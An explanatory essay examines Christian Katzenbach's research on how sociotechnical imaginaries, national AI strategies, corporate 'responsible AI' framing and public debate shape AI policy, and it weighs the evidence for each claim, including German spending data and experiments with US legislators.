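# Christian Katzenbach on how talk about AI shapes its governance

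## The claim and the ideas behind it

Christian Katzenbach, a professor of communication and media science at the University of Bremen in Germany, studies how public talk about artificial intelligence affects investment, laws and products. He argues that governments and the public help shape technology, whereas many people assume they only respond to what engineers invent. He says that when governments, companies and journalists describe AI as bound to transform society, other people invest and legislate on that basis, which helps bring about the AI described.

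The argument in its current form appears in the Weizenbaum Institute's announcement of a lecture in Berlin on 2 July 2026, *The Long and Quick Formation of Generative AI as Inevitable* (2026). According to the announcement, generative AI, which produces text and images on request, "did not simply arrive". National policy documents, corporate strategies, media controversies and bargaining among interested groups built it up as "an inevitable, transformative force". In this account, industry, government, academia and civil society have different interests but tell much the same story of disruption, competition and progress. This inevitability narrative treats the spread of AI as settled, so that people can only adapt to it. Katzenbach also planned to discuss current disputes over copyright, creative work and mental health, and how they shape "what generative AI actually becomes".

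Katzenbach studied communication, computer science and philosophy. According to ZeMKI, Bremen's centre for media and communication research, he helped build a group on internet policy at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin from 2011, and took up the Bremen chair in 2021. In *Who Shapes the Discussion on AI*, a University of Bremen article about his research, he rejects the view that "public debates and politics only react to technological developments". Rejecting that view commits him only to public debate having some influence on technology, which could be small. He also makes the similarly modest claim that public perception plays a role in how far politics limits a technology and in how the technology develops in practice. Other texts by Katzenbach and his co-authors make much stronger claims.

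### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Katzenbach's main concept comes from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how society and technology shape each other. STS researchers hold that a technology can usually develop in more than one direction, and that political, economic and cultural forces help determine which one it takes.

Cable television is a familiar example of a technology that could have served different kinds of society. In *From Here to Banality*, the communication scholar Vincent Mosco (2002) showed that American writers around 1970 promised almost everything for cable that others later promised for the internet. They said it would put voters in direct contact with candidates and give poor neighbourhoods their own programmes. One Washington think tank even offered it as a cure for urban riots. R. L. Smith, whose book *The Wired Nation* came out in 1972, shared the hope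 but thought that "short term commercial considerations" might dictate the form of the network.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 for visions that concern a way of living together as much as a device. In 2015, Jasanoff defined these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can deliver. One person's vision of a wired nation becomes an imaginary only once many people share it and repeat it in public, and institutions spend money or write rules to achieve it.

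Institutional backing also separates an imaginary from a frame or a narrative, terms media researchers use for the way people present an issue. Vanessa Richter, Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer made this distinction in a 2023 handbook chapter, now part of Richter's doctoral thesis, *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026). They wrote that frames and narratives belong mostly to the "communicative layer", while imaginaries also direct resources toward a future or toward stopping it.

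This breadth makes it harder to tell whether a vision influenced policy. If institutional backing is part of the definition, every imaginary comes with money or rules attached, so finding a vision and funding together does not show that the vision led to the funding. A government might subsidise cable to create jobs and later use the idea of the wired nation to justify the subsidy. To show that the vision had an effect, a researcher needs further evidence, such as the order of events or a comparison between countries that had similar technology and different visions.

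Influential backers do not guarantee success either. In *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne reviewed 306 articles that use the concept and concluded that visions do not become imaginaries automatically or in a linear way. One article concerned Swedish plans for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Technical experts and some policymakers supported the plans, but the wider public never took them up.

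### Promises, hype and myths

The sociology of expectations studies narrower and more practical statements about the future. Mads Borup and colleagues defined expectations in 2006 as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". People use them to attract attention, justify an investment or coordinate partners. For example, a telephone company's forecast of how many households will pay for fast internet is an expectation. The forecast sounds reasonable because of the imaginary of the wired nation, in which citizens are better informed and local democracy is livelier.

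Harro Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, an idea that Van Lente later developed with Arie Rip. The process starts with a vague promise, such as an electronic highway into every home. If people with budgets believe it, they begin to treat it as a task. Engineers have to specify how much the cable should carry, and a company that lays no cable has to explain itself to its shareholders. Funding then gives the project some protection from ordinary commercial pressure, and the results lead to a new and more specific promise. Over several rounds the gap between promise and product may close, though it does not always. Smith's book has an example of a promise becoming a requirement. After recalling the federal money that built the interstate roads, Smith wrote that the country should make "a similar national commitment for an electronic highway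 system". Mosco observed that by then hardly anyone questioned the need for the highway, though people still disagreed about how to build it.

STS researchers use the term performativity for a statement's capacity to help bring about what it describes. Brigitte Nerlich (2017) explained that when people portray the future in a certain way, they set off actions in the present, such as investments, that help bring that future about.

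Hype is a surge of inflated public expectations that draws attention and money to a technology. Joly and Le Renard (2021) traced it to a mismatch of timing. Innovators have to convince several audiences at once, which tempts them to oversell, and the promised change usually takes longer than expected, which leads to disappointment.

The American market for home internet went through such a cycle around 2000. According to Mosco, the belief that "if you build it, they will come", combined with faith in free markets, sped up deregulation and a rush of investment. Some companies inflated their forecasts of demand. By 2002 fast connections were available to almost every American family, but many saw no compelling reason to pay for one, and the US telecommunications industry had shed half a million jobs. The talk had helped to get networks built but had not produced the customers on time. Fast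 internet later became ordinary in American homes, so it is still hard to say whether the forecasts were wrong or early. Mosco's historical essay does not separate the effect of the stories from that of cheap capital or fraud, but it does show that performativity comes in degrees, since a prediction can attract heavy investment even when the demand it predicts does not arrive on time.

Katzenbach's project on AI at the Humboldt Institute (HIIG), which began in October 2018, started from the hype about AI. According to HIIG's *The discursive and political construction of AI*, the project took this hype seriously because "the expectations and investments it generates are real", whether or not the claims had substance. Katzenbach's argument therefore does not depend on AI being overrated. An accurate forecast can also be performative, and impressive AI systems neither refute nor confirm the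 argument.

Mosco's idea of myth makes accuracy matter even less. Myths "are neither true nor false, but living or dead", a phrase Mosco took from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, as IFTF's review of Mosco's book *The Digital Sublime* noted. Such a myth is a story that helps people make sense of their world, and it lives as long as they think and act by it. The myth of the wired home survived the crash that should have killed it. In the middle of the slump, one left-wing think tank was still calling for lighter regulation of telephone companies so that they would build broadband faster.

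Mosco also found that enthusiasts forget their predecessors. Admirers of the telegraph expected it to end war, and some sixty years later admirers of radio expected the same. Each technology then became dull. Electric light stopped drawing crowds within a few years, and Mosco argued that electricity gained its greatest material power just when people stopped noticing it. Katzenbach's project description similarly says that people will come to take AI for granted, and that "what exactly we take for granted is still contested". If that is right, the current talk about AI matters because groups are still settling choices that will later seem natural.

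In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach used the concepts of imaginaries, expectations and myths together to study national AI strategies. These government documents combine a vision of AI with funding and planned rules.

### How Mager and Katzenbach changed the concept

Jasanoff and Kim originally tied imaginaries to the state, which selects priorities and pays for infrastructure. In 2015, Jasanoff widened the concept to include companies, social movements and professional bodies. *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, Mager and Katzenbach's introduction to a 2021 journal issue, builds on this wider concept and describes imaginaries as "multiple, contested, and commodified".

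All three adjectives fit the wired home. Several visions of it existed at once, from the community channel to the shopping terminal, and their supporters competed for the same licences and subsidies. Companies also sold the vision along with the subscription. "Commodified" here means roughly that a picture of the good society becomes part of a business model. Two years earlier, Katzenbach had already complained about what such competition leaves out: "I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI as a public good." The full interview, with the researcher Nicolas Nova, takes its title from this line (Nova, 2019, *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI*).

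Mager and Katzenbach also concluded that technology companies increasingly dominate the imagining of future society and "partly absorb public institutions' ability to govern these very futures". They based this empirical claim on the case studies in the journal issue they were introducing. Katzenbach's group has since used interviews and social media data to examine which groups promote which visions.

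Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer addressed how imaginaries can be multiple and contested yet also "collectively held". They argued that a vision may become collective only after groups have negotiated over it in public. They conceded that the concept "remains underdeveloped" and that researchers measure it in very different ways. They wanted studies to record who promotes a vision, why those promoters call it desirable, how distant and how certain they make it sound, and whom it would affect.

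A newer definition, which Saba Rebecca Brause developed with Katzenbach, Schäfer and others, responds to some of these problems. Katzenbach and Richter used it in their conference paper for *AI Industry Expectations and Underperforming Imaginaries*, a panel by Stanusch, Rogers and colleagues (2024). It defines imaginaries as "publicly constructed visions of (un)desirable socio-technical futures" that guide action, mobilise resources and lay out paths for "the materialisation or prevention of those futures". Feared futures now count equally with hoped-for ones, so a warning that the wired home would let companies record what each family watches is also an imaginary, and it may lead to a privacy law.

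The newer definition also drops the condition that institutions have already stabilised the vision, and a later wording changes the conference paper's claim that such visions "guide" action to "can guide". Both changes make the concept easier to test, because researchers can now investigate whether a vision influenced any spending, which was previously partly a matter of definition.

### Three claims of rising strength

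Katzenbach and his co-authors move between three claims that need different amounts of evidence:

- The understanding claim: talk affects how people understand AI.
- The policy claim: talk affects what governments fund, permit and forbid.
- The technology claim: talk affects what AI becomes.

In their handbook chapter, Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer wrote that the understanding of AI is "to a considerable degree socially constructed", and that imaginaries influence how institutions deal with the technology and how the industry develops it. The strength of their wording varies even within the chapter. Near the start, they gave public imagination a pivotal role in "determining trajectories of AI", but in the conclusion they wrote that visions of the future "may influence" how the public and decision-makers approach a technology.

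The claim that talk about AI shapes how people understand it is the easiest to accept, because most people have no direct knowledge of how AI systems work and rely on what others tell them. The claim that talk shapes policy is harder to establish, because technical progress might drive both. Governments might have subsidised cable because it had become cheap and useful, and the speeches about a wired nation might have had no effect on the decision. A study that shows only that visions and budgets rose together cannot distinguish between these explanations.

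How much evidence the claim about technology needs depends on what "AI" means in it. If the word covers the systems together with their uses, owners and legal limits, any effect on policy is already an effect on what AI becomes. The examples in the HIIG project description fit this broad reading, including whether cities should rebuild their streets for driverless cars and whether platforms should filter hate speech automatically. The claim can also be read more narrowly, as being about what engineers build, how it works and what it can do. Katzenbach and Richter seem to mean this as well when they write, in the 2024 conference paper, that imaginaries have a "decisive role in shaping the future design of AI systems". Their material there was a survey of experts, Twitter posts and interviews, which shows what people said about AI but includes no case in which a design team chose one system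 over another because of a public vision. To support the narrow reading, a researcher would have to find a design that was technically and commercially possible and show that talk about AI helped to rule it out.

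## How national AI strategies turn predictions into commitments

Katzenbach's main evidence that talk about AI shapes policy comes from *Talking AI into Being* (2021), his study with Bareis of national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. If predictions about AI turn into commitments, that should be visible in these documents.

Bareis and Katzenbach read 14 documents, five from the United States and three from each of the other countries. The documents vary widely and include a plan from China's State Council, two summaries of Pentagon strategies, a report by the French mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and a web page. Each text had to be officially labelled an AI strategy under a government in office between 2016 and 2020, and had to contain at least some measures. They made an exception for one American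 text from 2021, after Joe Biden had become president. They left out three reports that Barack Obama's administration published in late 2016, so the American vision in the study is mostly that of Donald Trump's first term.

They first read every document closely, regardless of its country, and noted the main themes. They then grouped the themes into "building blocks" and worked out how the blocks fit together into a story. They deliberately focused more on how governments argue than on the funding and regulation those governments announce. This limits the study, because its boldest conclusion is about funding and regulation.

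### The steps from prediction to lock-in

Some leaders present AI as a break with everything that came before. China's State Council wrote in 2017 that AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". Others present it as the latest in a line of national triumphs. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, recalled American oil and American medicine before turning to machine learning. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both versions support the inevitability narrative, because in both the technology seems to advance by itself.

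International competition then makes AI seem necessary as well as inevitable. Governments tie AI to economic growth, and growth to the security and survival of society, so a country that falls behind in AI appears to risk all three. The German government warned in its general technology strategy of 2018 that "the fast beat the slow". If governments only expected AI to spread, they could wait and buy it from abroad, but believing in a race gives them a reason to fund their own.

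Next, leaders admit that nobody knows where AI will lead, and list their hopes and fears. This uncertainty creates a need for someone to take charge. Macron told his audience in 2018, "You can count on me," and promised a European renaissance. Kratsios spread the task across industry, universities and government. According to Bareis and Katzenbach, hopes and fears both help a leader, because people rush towards a future that looks bright, and unpopular decisions are easier to justify when it looks dark.

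Each government supplies its own vision of a good society, which in China's case is an "all-encompassing and ubiquitous intelligent environment". It then backs this vision with money, ethical principles and laws. Bareis and Katzenbach call the strategies at this point "the crucial hinge" between ideas and the projects, infrastructure and organisations that carry them out.

The last step is lock-in, when earlier commitments make a chosen path hard to leave. Bareis and Katzenbach describe two ways this happens. Once projects are running, doubters have lost the argument and political action keeps pushing in the same direction. Leaders have also staked their reputations, and a government that has promised an AI breakthrough has to show industry and voters some success. It is less clear how firmly the two researchers hold this view, since they write in the abstract that the strategies "yield a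 performative lock-in function" but in the body that path dependence "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road". They add that a vision will meet resistance and obstacles, such as patent lawsuits or the fall of a government, and that the path from talk to technology is not linear.

### An unstoppable technology that leaders can steer

The story turns to leadership after presenting AI as a force of nature, though it is hard to see what a president could do about such a force. Bareis and Katzenbach call this turn a "somewhat inconsistent departure" from the earlier determinism. They explain it by its usefulness, since the first part creates urgency and the second gives politicians a role.

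This need not be a contradiction, though. A government can believe that AI will spread regardless and still try to shape the form it takes. Read this way, the only option the strategies rule out is doing without AI, and its form remains open. This reading fits the evidence better, because the four governments wanted quite different things.

Germany's government concentrated on manufacturing, under the slogan "AI made in Germany", and stressed self-determination and other values from its constitution. Macron offered a humanist vision with a strong state, in which AI would help detect diseases and clean up city transport. The Trump administration praised the free market and the American worker and wanted to remove barriers to innovation. China's leaders expected AI to help them monitor and steer society by warning early of unrest and gauging the public's psychological state. They were also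 by far the most specific. In *Global AI race* (2018), a shorter comparison of the French, American and Chinese strategies, Bareis and Katzenbach report that the Chinese action plan even called for consumer drones to be able to steady their cameras to 0.005 degrees by 2020.

The story that the strategies share is harder to assess than these differences. Bareis and Katzenbach count claims that AI breaks with history and claims that it continues history as claims of inevitability, and they count both hope and fear as calls for leadership. It is hard to imagine an ambitious AI strategy that would not fit this scheme. They suggest that it may also apply to nanotechnology, quantum computing and bioengineering, though they did not test this. If it does, governments may tell the same story about any technology they want to fund, and the story alone could not explain why one technology spread further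 than another.

### AI as a technical fix

Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that tales about AI excite people's fantasies yet "undermine political imagination", because they raise hopes of a comforting technical fix for structural social problems. Their clearest example is the Chinese plan, which presents AI as an opportunity at a time when the country faces an ageing population and environmental limits. They quote the legal scholar Julia Powles, who complained that the aim is always to repair AI systems and never to use a different system or none.

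Katzenbach had made a similar complaint in the 2019 interview that HIIG published. He said that visions of AI as a public good were missing, as were "scenarios that do without AI", in which a society marks out areas where it does not want machines to sort people or decide about them. He noted that the French strategy did call AI a public good, but objected that concrete plans, despite some talk of ethics and humanity, mostly followed economic and technical arguments about what is possible, convenient or efficient.

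The complaint about missing options accurately describes the strategies, but the broader claim that AI talk narrows political imagination needs other evidence. AI strategies offer AI as the answer because that is what officials write them to do. A government may discuss AI for elderly care in one document and pension reform in another. To show that the first had crowded out the second, a researcher would have to compare what that government wrote about ageing before and after it became interested in AI.

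### Promised and spent in Germany

A close reading of strategies cannot show what happened after their publication. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, makes this point about *Talking AI into Being* and similar work, noting that policy texts reveal intentions more reliably than implementation or social outcomes. In 2018 Katzenbach and Bareis wrote that the strategies "powerfully co-produce the very future they envision", but a year later Katzenbach was more cautious. He told HIIG's interviewer that their effect on policy was "hard to evaluate for now", that they were rather short on concrete measures, and that they most probably reflected ideas already circulating in each country. He compared them to Europe's smoking bans, which he thought would probably have failed if Europeans had not already been growing more interested in health.

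France showed early on that a vision for AI does not always become a commitment. Villani's report proposed four priority sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. Bareis and Katzenbach noted that Macron took up only health and transport in the speech that launched the strategy. He also left out proposals for a public laboratory on the future of work and for funding to retrain employees. He did promise €1.5 billion over his term, mostly for research and industrial projects.

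Germany's government set aside €3 billion for AI up to 2025 in its 2018 strategy and announced another €2 billion in 2020 as part of its pandemic stimulus. In March 2024 the conservative opposition asked how much of the €5 billion the government had paid out. The government answered that it had so far made €3.5 billion available, including all €2 billion from the stimulus (Bundesregierung, 2024). It had spent about €1.97 billion and committed a little over €1.04 billion more, which together make up about 60 per cent of the sum announced, with less than two years left.

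The shortfall arose mainly before the money reached the budget. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, ministries had directed €3.38 billion to specific projects by June 2024, nearly all of the €3.5 billion available to them. The government also planned to fund 100 new AI professorships by 2025. It reached that number in 2022 and had created 150 by 2023. These figures support a modest version of the lock-in claim. The announcement bound the government only loosely, but ministries used most of the money once it was in the budget, and a professorship usually outlasts the government that funded it.

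The effects of the spending are much harder to determine. The OECD found that the German strategy had no detailed roadmap and, with few exceptions, no targets or indicators for measuring progress. In another answer to parliament, the German government put its AI investment for the 2022 and 2023 budget years at €1.54 billion. The questioners had asked for separate figures for smaller companies and start-ups, infrastructure, research and professorships, but the government could clearly assign only about €730 million to those categories.

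Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government, which took office in 2025, has since replaced the framework but kept the aim. A paper published by Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, calls the new High-Tech Agenda a "radical new start" that favours measurable results and a few key technologies over the broad approach of earlier strategies. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German AI expert network, describes the same agenda as building on the objectives of the national AI strategy. The government also still uses the language of a race. In the *Hightech Agenda Deutschland*, ministers say they want to catapult Germany back to the top of international technology competition.

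The promises have also become more exact. By May 2026 the federal research ministry was aiming for AI to account for 10 per cent of German economic output by 2030, according to a leaflet on its AI plans (BMFTR 2026). Van Lente's account of how promises turn into requirements would predict such a change. But AI systems improved enormously between 2018 and 2026, so even a government with no earlier strategy to defend might have set the same target.

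### What survived in Washington

American policy is a harder test for lock-in because control of the White House changed hands repeatedly. The Obama administration's 2016 reports dealt at length with fairness, safety and international cooperation. Bareis and Katzenbach observed that the Trump administration did not mention ethics or privacy at its 2018 White House summit on AI and industry. It also loosened rules for self-driving cars, drones and medical diagnosis. But unclassified federal funding for AI research grew by more than 40 per cent from 2015 to 2018, across both presidencies.

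Biden later moved back towards regulation. His executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI.

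The race narrative outlasted each change of government after 2017, but the rules did not. Biden's officials had used the narrative too. In the 2021 text that Bareis and Katzenbach included in their analysis, they wrote that American prosperity "hinges on foundational investments in our technological leadership". That text concerned a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, which also kept a place in Trump's 2025 plan.

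How easily a government can abandon a commitment seems to depend on the form the commitment took. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, but closing a research programme disappoints the universities that use it. *Looking through a policy window*, an earlier study of US federal AI policy, helps explain why the ethical part of that policy was so easy to remove. It found that advocates had won remarkable attention for AI ethics, but that policymakers had added ethics to a traditional strategy built on economic and geopolitical goals. In 2025 the Trump administration could remove much of the ethical part and leave the rest of the strategy intact.

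China and the United States do compete in AI, and each can see what the other spends, so a government might keep talking about a race because there is one. That the race narrative has lasted so long therefore does not show that it drives policy.

### Whether talk moves legislators

Some legal scholars go further than Katzenbach. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine argues from case studies that the stories policymakers tell themselves determine what AI regulation covers. Case studies can show that a law fits a story, but not what legislators would have done with a different story. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, in studies independent of Katzenbach's group, have come closer to measuring how stories affect legislators.

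Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether members of the US Congress take up AI when the public talks about it. The data, from 2017 to 2019, were about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to sort the tweets and articles by whether they presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition. The statistical models accounted for each series' dependence on its own past, so that two rising trends would not automatically be mistaken for influence.

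Schiff found that when public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation in a given week, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22.4 per cent. Congress had only a slight effect on public tweeting, at 2.4 per cent. The public's effect on Congress was 20.2 per cent for tweets about innovation alone, but was not statistically significant for tweets about ethics or competition.

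The result for competition matters most for Katzenbach's argument, because competition is the part of the government story that lasted. Its share of congressional tweets on AI rose from almost nothing to about a quarter over the three years, with no sign that the public led Congress. Schiff suggests that politicians may turn to military and geopolitical experts on competition. However, only 187 congressional tweets mentioned it, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Schiff also warns that outside events might have influenced both the public and Congress. Tweets are also only a sign of attention, which may not lead to votes.

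An experiment can address the problem of outside events by assigning messages at random. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports one that Schiff and Schiff conducted with more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Working with an AI think tank, they sent out six versions of an email in late 2021 (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some legislators received a story, for example about rivalry with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received factual information about AI, and a control group received background on the think tank. Every email also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

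Legislators who received a story engaged 34 per cent more than the control group, and those who received expert information engaged 28 per cent more. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* treats stories and expert information as equally effective. These are relative increases, so the number of offices that responded may still be small.

These results are weaker evidence for the power of narratives than they first seem. Stories had no clear advantage over facts, so legislators may have responded because the email offered more about AI than an introduction to a think tank did. It also made no difference whether an email stressed economic and technological competition or ethics. If the race narrative were especially persuasive, the emails about competition should have drawn more engagement. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage, which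 suggests that outside messages are most likely to have an effect before a government has settled on a policy.

Schiff and Schiff found the same pattern in both parties, but they ran their experiment when AI was still a minor and largely bipartisan topic. *How new issues become polarized*, a later study that includes a survey of 129 state legislators, examines whether that early agreement will last. If it does not, legislators may start to judge an email about China or wrongful arrest by which party usually makes that kind of argument.

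## How companies and other groups promote their visions of AI

### The promise that AI will fix it

Companies often present AI to legislators as the answer to problems they have raised. When members of the US Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about misinformation, hate speech and privacy in 2018, he answered more than a dozen times with phrases such as "AI will fix this". Katzenbach (2019) criticised this answer in a short piece for *Busted*, a book about fifty internet myths. He regards it as an example of the technical fix, which he and Bareis later criticised in national AI strategies.

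Katzenbach objects that people disagree about what a solution would look like. Filtering software may get better at detecting hate speech, but it cannot settle how much free expression a society should give up to prevent harm, because that question has no single right answer. Driverless cars might be safer by some criteria and still leave large parts of the population without good transport. The objection holds even if the software works as intended. But human moderators cannot strike a balance that everyone accepts either, so the objection gives no reason to prefer them to software.

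He also thinks the phrase hides the people behind the technology. Some develop mathematical models and others label training pictures one by one. The companies that sell the technology build their own commercial interests and assumptions into it. Katzenbach still expects AI to be useful, and concedes that "humans using AI might fix some things".

Katzenbach (2021) argues in *AI will fix this* that social media platforms came to rely on AI to moderate posts at least as much because of public and legal pressure as because of a breakthrough in the technology, which is the usual explanation. Platforms faced growing public demands to take responsibility for their users' posts, and lawmakers made them more liable for those posts. A platform that risks a fine over a single post has a reason to check every post, and at the scale of Facebook or YouTube only software can do that.

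Talk about AI could lead to laws that in practice require its use. A platform under criticism might promise that software will find the offending posts. Lawmakers may then see automated filtering as feasible, come to expect it, and write rules with short deadlines or heavy liability that a large platform can meet only by filtering. The platform then needs the software to comply with the law, and invests in more of it.

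European copyright law followed roughly this path. In 2007 YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with files supplied by rights holders. In 2016 the European Commission proposed a law that named "effective content recognition technologies" as a measure platforms could take. The final directive of 2019 dropped those words but required platforms to make their best efforts to keep out works that rights holders had identified. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice acknowledged that platforms with very many uploads could do this only with automatic filters. However, the Commission could point to a product that already worked, so it is unclear how much the industry's promises influenced the law.

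Copyrighted material is also the easiest content to filter. In *Algorithmic Content Moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) distinguish tools that match uploads against known files from tools that use machine learning to make predictions. A matching tool needs only a copy of the song or film. To find hate speech that nobody has posted before, a platform must predict whether a new sentence breaks a rule, and people may disagree about the rule.

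Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly illegal posts. Zuckerberg's assurance to Congress, the best-known promise that AI would help with hate speech, came the following year. This order fits Katzenbach's account, in which stricter liability leads platforms both to screen posts automatically and to present AI as a solution. Gorwa and Katzenbach's article likewise describes companies and legislators looking for technical solutions at the same time, as government pressure grows. By the time of a talk announced in ADM Nordic's *ADM Talk*, Katzenbach could say that all major platforms used such solutions for copyright, hate speech and misinformation. There is good reason to think that legal pressure and promises of automation reinforce each other, but less reason to think that the companies' promises started the process.

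### "Responsible AI" as a hedge

In the late 2010s, governments had written few rules specifically for AI, and companies could not know which rules would come. In *Strategising imaginaries*, Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2025) used company documents from 2017 to 2023 to examine how companies based in China, Germany and the US handled this uncertainty. They found that companies promoted visions such as "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good", both in their publications and by building networks with other groups. The researchers call these visions "hedging" imaginaries. In finance, to hedge is to take a second position that limits the loss if the first goes wrong.

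Talking about "responsible AI" can help a company whatever lawmakers decide. If they don't regulate AI, the company's own principles take the place of a law and help it argue that none is needed. If they do, the company already has an ethics team, procedures and a vocabulary, and can suggest that the law adopt them. The phrase is also vague enough to use in countries whose governments want different things from AI.

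It is less clear whether these visions have changed any law. *Strategising Imaginaries of AI Governance* (2024), the announcement of a talk on an early version of the study at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (MPIWG) in Berlin, claims that the visions "shape public policies that ultimately serve corporate interests". The published abstract is more cautious. It no longer mentions public policies, and credits companies with shaping the "normative framing and socio-material infrastructure" of AI governance. Company documents are good evidence of what companies recommended, but to show that lawmakers listened, a researcher would have to check whether successive drafts of a law moved towards those recommendations.

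Governments also influenced companies' visions of AI. Mao, Richter and Katzenbach's 2024 list of slogans included "AI made in Europe", which closely resembles the German government's "AI made in Germany". According to the announcement, companies adapted their visions to national policy agendas and public feeling. The EU's expert group on AI put "trustworthy AI" in the title of its 2019 ethics guidelines, so a company that used the phrase afterwards may simply have been repeating language its future regulators favoured.

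Researchers outside Katzenbach's group have studied the regulation itself. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared the 2019 guidelines with the EU's binding AI Act of 2024 and its voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They coded each text for features such as the future it promises, the risks it names and the groups it treats as fit to govern AI. They conclude that large technology companies have become co-producers of the rules in sensitive areas such as systemic risk.

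Oleart and Flores Moleón's case is strongest for the code of practice, because the industry helped write its commitments. They also note that the technology industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry, with Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google among the biggest spenders. Lobbying money and a role in drafting give companies an opportunity to influence the rules, but a text may resemble company thinking for other reasons. Critics whom they cite attribute the EU's turn to ethics in 2019 to industry pressure against binding rules. If companies did hope that ethical principles would spare them a law, they failed within five years. The effort could still have benefited them, since they then gained a say in how they would comply.

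### Who was heard on Twitter

Because a company's vision becomes a shared one only if other people pass it on, Richter, Katzenbach and two colleagues studied which accounts stood out in discussions of AI on Twitter from 2012 to 2021. They collected tweets in German and English, mapped who retweeted whom, and picked out the top 100 accounts for each language and year, or 2,000 entries in all. They then classified the accounts by hand. Richter explains that they recorded each account's sector and level, such as whether it represented one person, a department, a whole organisation or an association.

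The media researcher Axel Bruns took notes on an early version of the results at a conference. According to his notes, *German and English Sociotechnical Imaginaries in the AI Debate* (Bruns, 2023), media accounts were at first the largest group in the German discussion, but research, government and NGO accounts gradually replaced them. National and European bodies also became more prominent, partly because people were discussing EU regulation. In the English discussion, industry accounts and later technology influencers took over from media and celebrities.

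The published article presents the same contrast as one between Germany and the US. According to ZeMKI's summary, *New publication about stakeholders in the US and German AI discourse* (2026), the groups in the German debate became institutionalised, while the American data contain strong shifts in who took part and at what level. Tweets in English are a poor proxy for the American debate, though, because people in Britain, India and many other countries also tweet about AI in English. Some of the difference may come from comparing a global language with a mostly national one.

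The study also measures prominence, which is only part of influence. A widely retweeted account may promote AI or attack it, and a ministry may ignore it either way. ZeMKI adds that the political and economic framings of this early period still influence the regulation of generative AI, but the study's data cannot establish this because they end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

Schiff found that members of Congress followed the public in posting about AI and innovation, so prominence on Twitter might still matter in Washington. If industry accounts and influencers led the English-language discussion, they may have helped set the topics that reached Congress. To test this, a researcher would have to separate company accounts and their followers from the rest of the public in Schiff's data.

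### What people in the field told interviewers

Richter, Katzenbach and Jing Zeng looked beyond public statements by interviewing 40 experts (12 in Germany, 18 in the US and 10 in China) in 2022 and 2023. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers noted which vision of AI each person described, who was promoting it, who would benefit and what its consequences might be.

People in Germany, the US and China all spoke of a race, but they had different goals. In Germany the goal was digital sovereignty, which government bodies, industry associations and NGOs hoped to achieve through well-regulated innovation, with European rules that other countries might copy. In the US it was global dominance, and supporters of that goal wanted to stop the country from adopting European-style digital rules. Chinese interviewees combined national pride with worries about imported chips and about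 state support that favours large companies over small inventive teams. They admired ChatGPT and described Europe's data protection law as a "perfect protocol". The researchers call the three countries' shared fear of falling behind an "AI imposter syndrome".

The Chinese interviews contain the most direct evidence that official visions change what people do. One interviewee recalled being told, after finishing a degree in Britain, "If your business isn't about AI, you might as well stay abroad", because Chinese policy favoured only AI and semiconductors. Another said that Chinese technology companies keep following trends set by the government or investors, such as the metaverse one year and large language models the next, while few people do basic research. If that is accurate, expectations were steering engineers towards some technologies and away from others. But these are the impressions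 of two people, and the success of ChatGPT would have drawn engineers to language models under any policy.

Some Chinese interviewees doubted that their country could produce its own breakthroughs. By 2025, as Richter notes, the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so. The expectation of falling behind was not self-fulfilling, and may even have encouraged people to work harder to catch up.

#### AI as a tool

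The main rival to the idea of an AI race was the view that AI is a tool for which people remain responsible. In Germany, academics promoted this view first, and some NGOs and companies later joined them. In the US, its supporters included academics, NGOs, journalists and researchers inside technology companies. One American compared AI to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. People who hold this view tend to dislike both utopian and apocalyptic predictions, and they want separate rules for particular uses of AI.

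The comparison is limited because some AI systems choose their next step, unlike a hammer. The point about responsibility can hold without it, since a company can be answerable for a system that acts on its own. Katzenbach also shares this view. In 2019 he wrote that AI "is not an autonomous agent but constructed by humans and society", taking one side of a dispute that his group later studied. Academics made up 16 of the 40 interviewees, so the prominence of the tool view in this sample is weak evidence that it is popular elsewhere.

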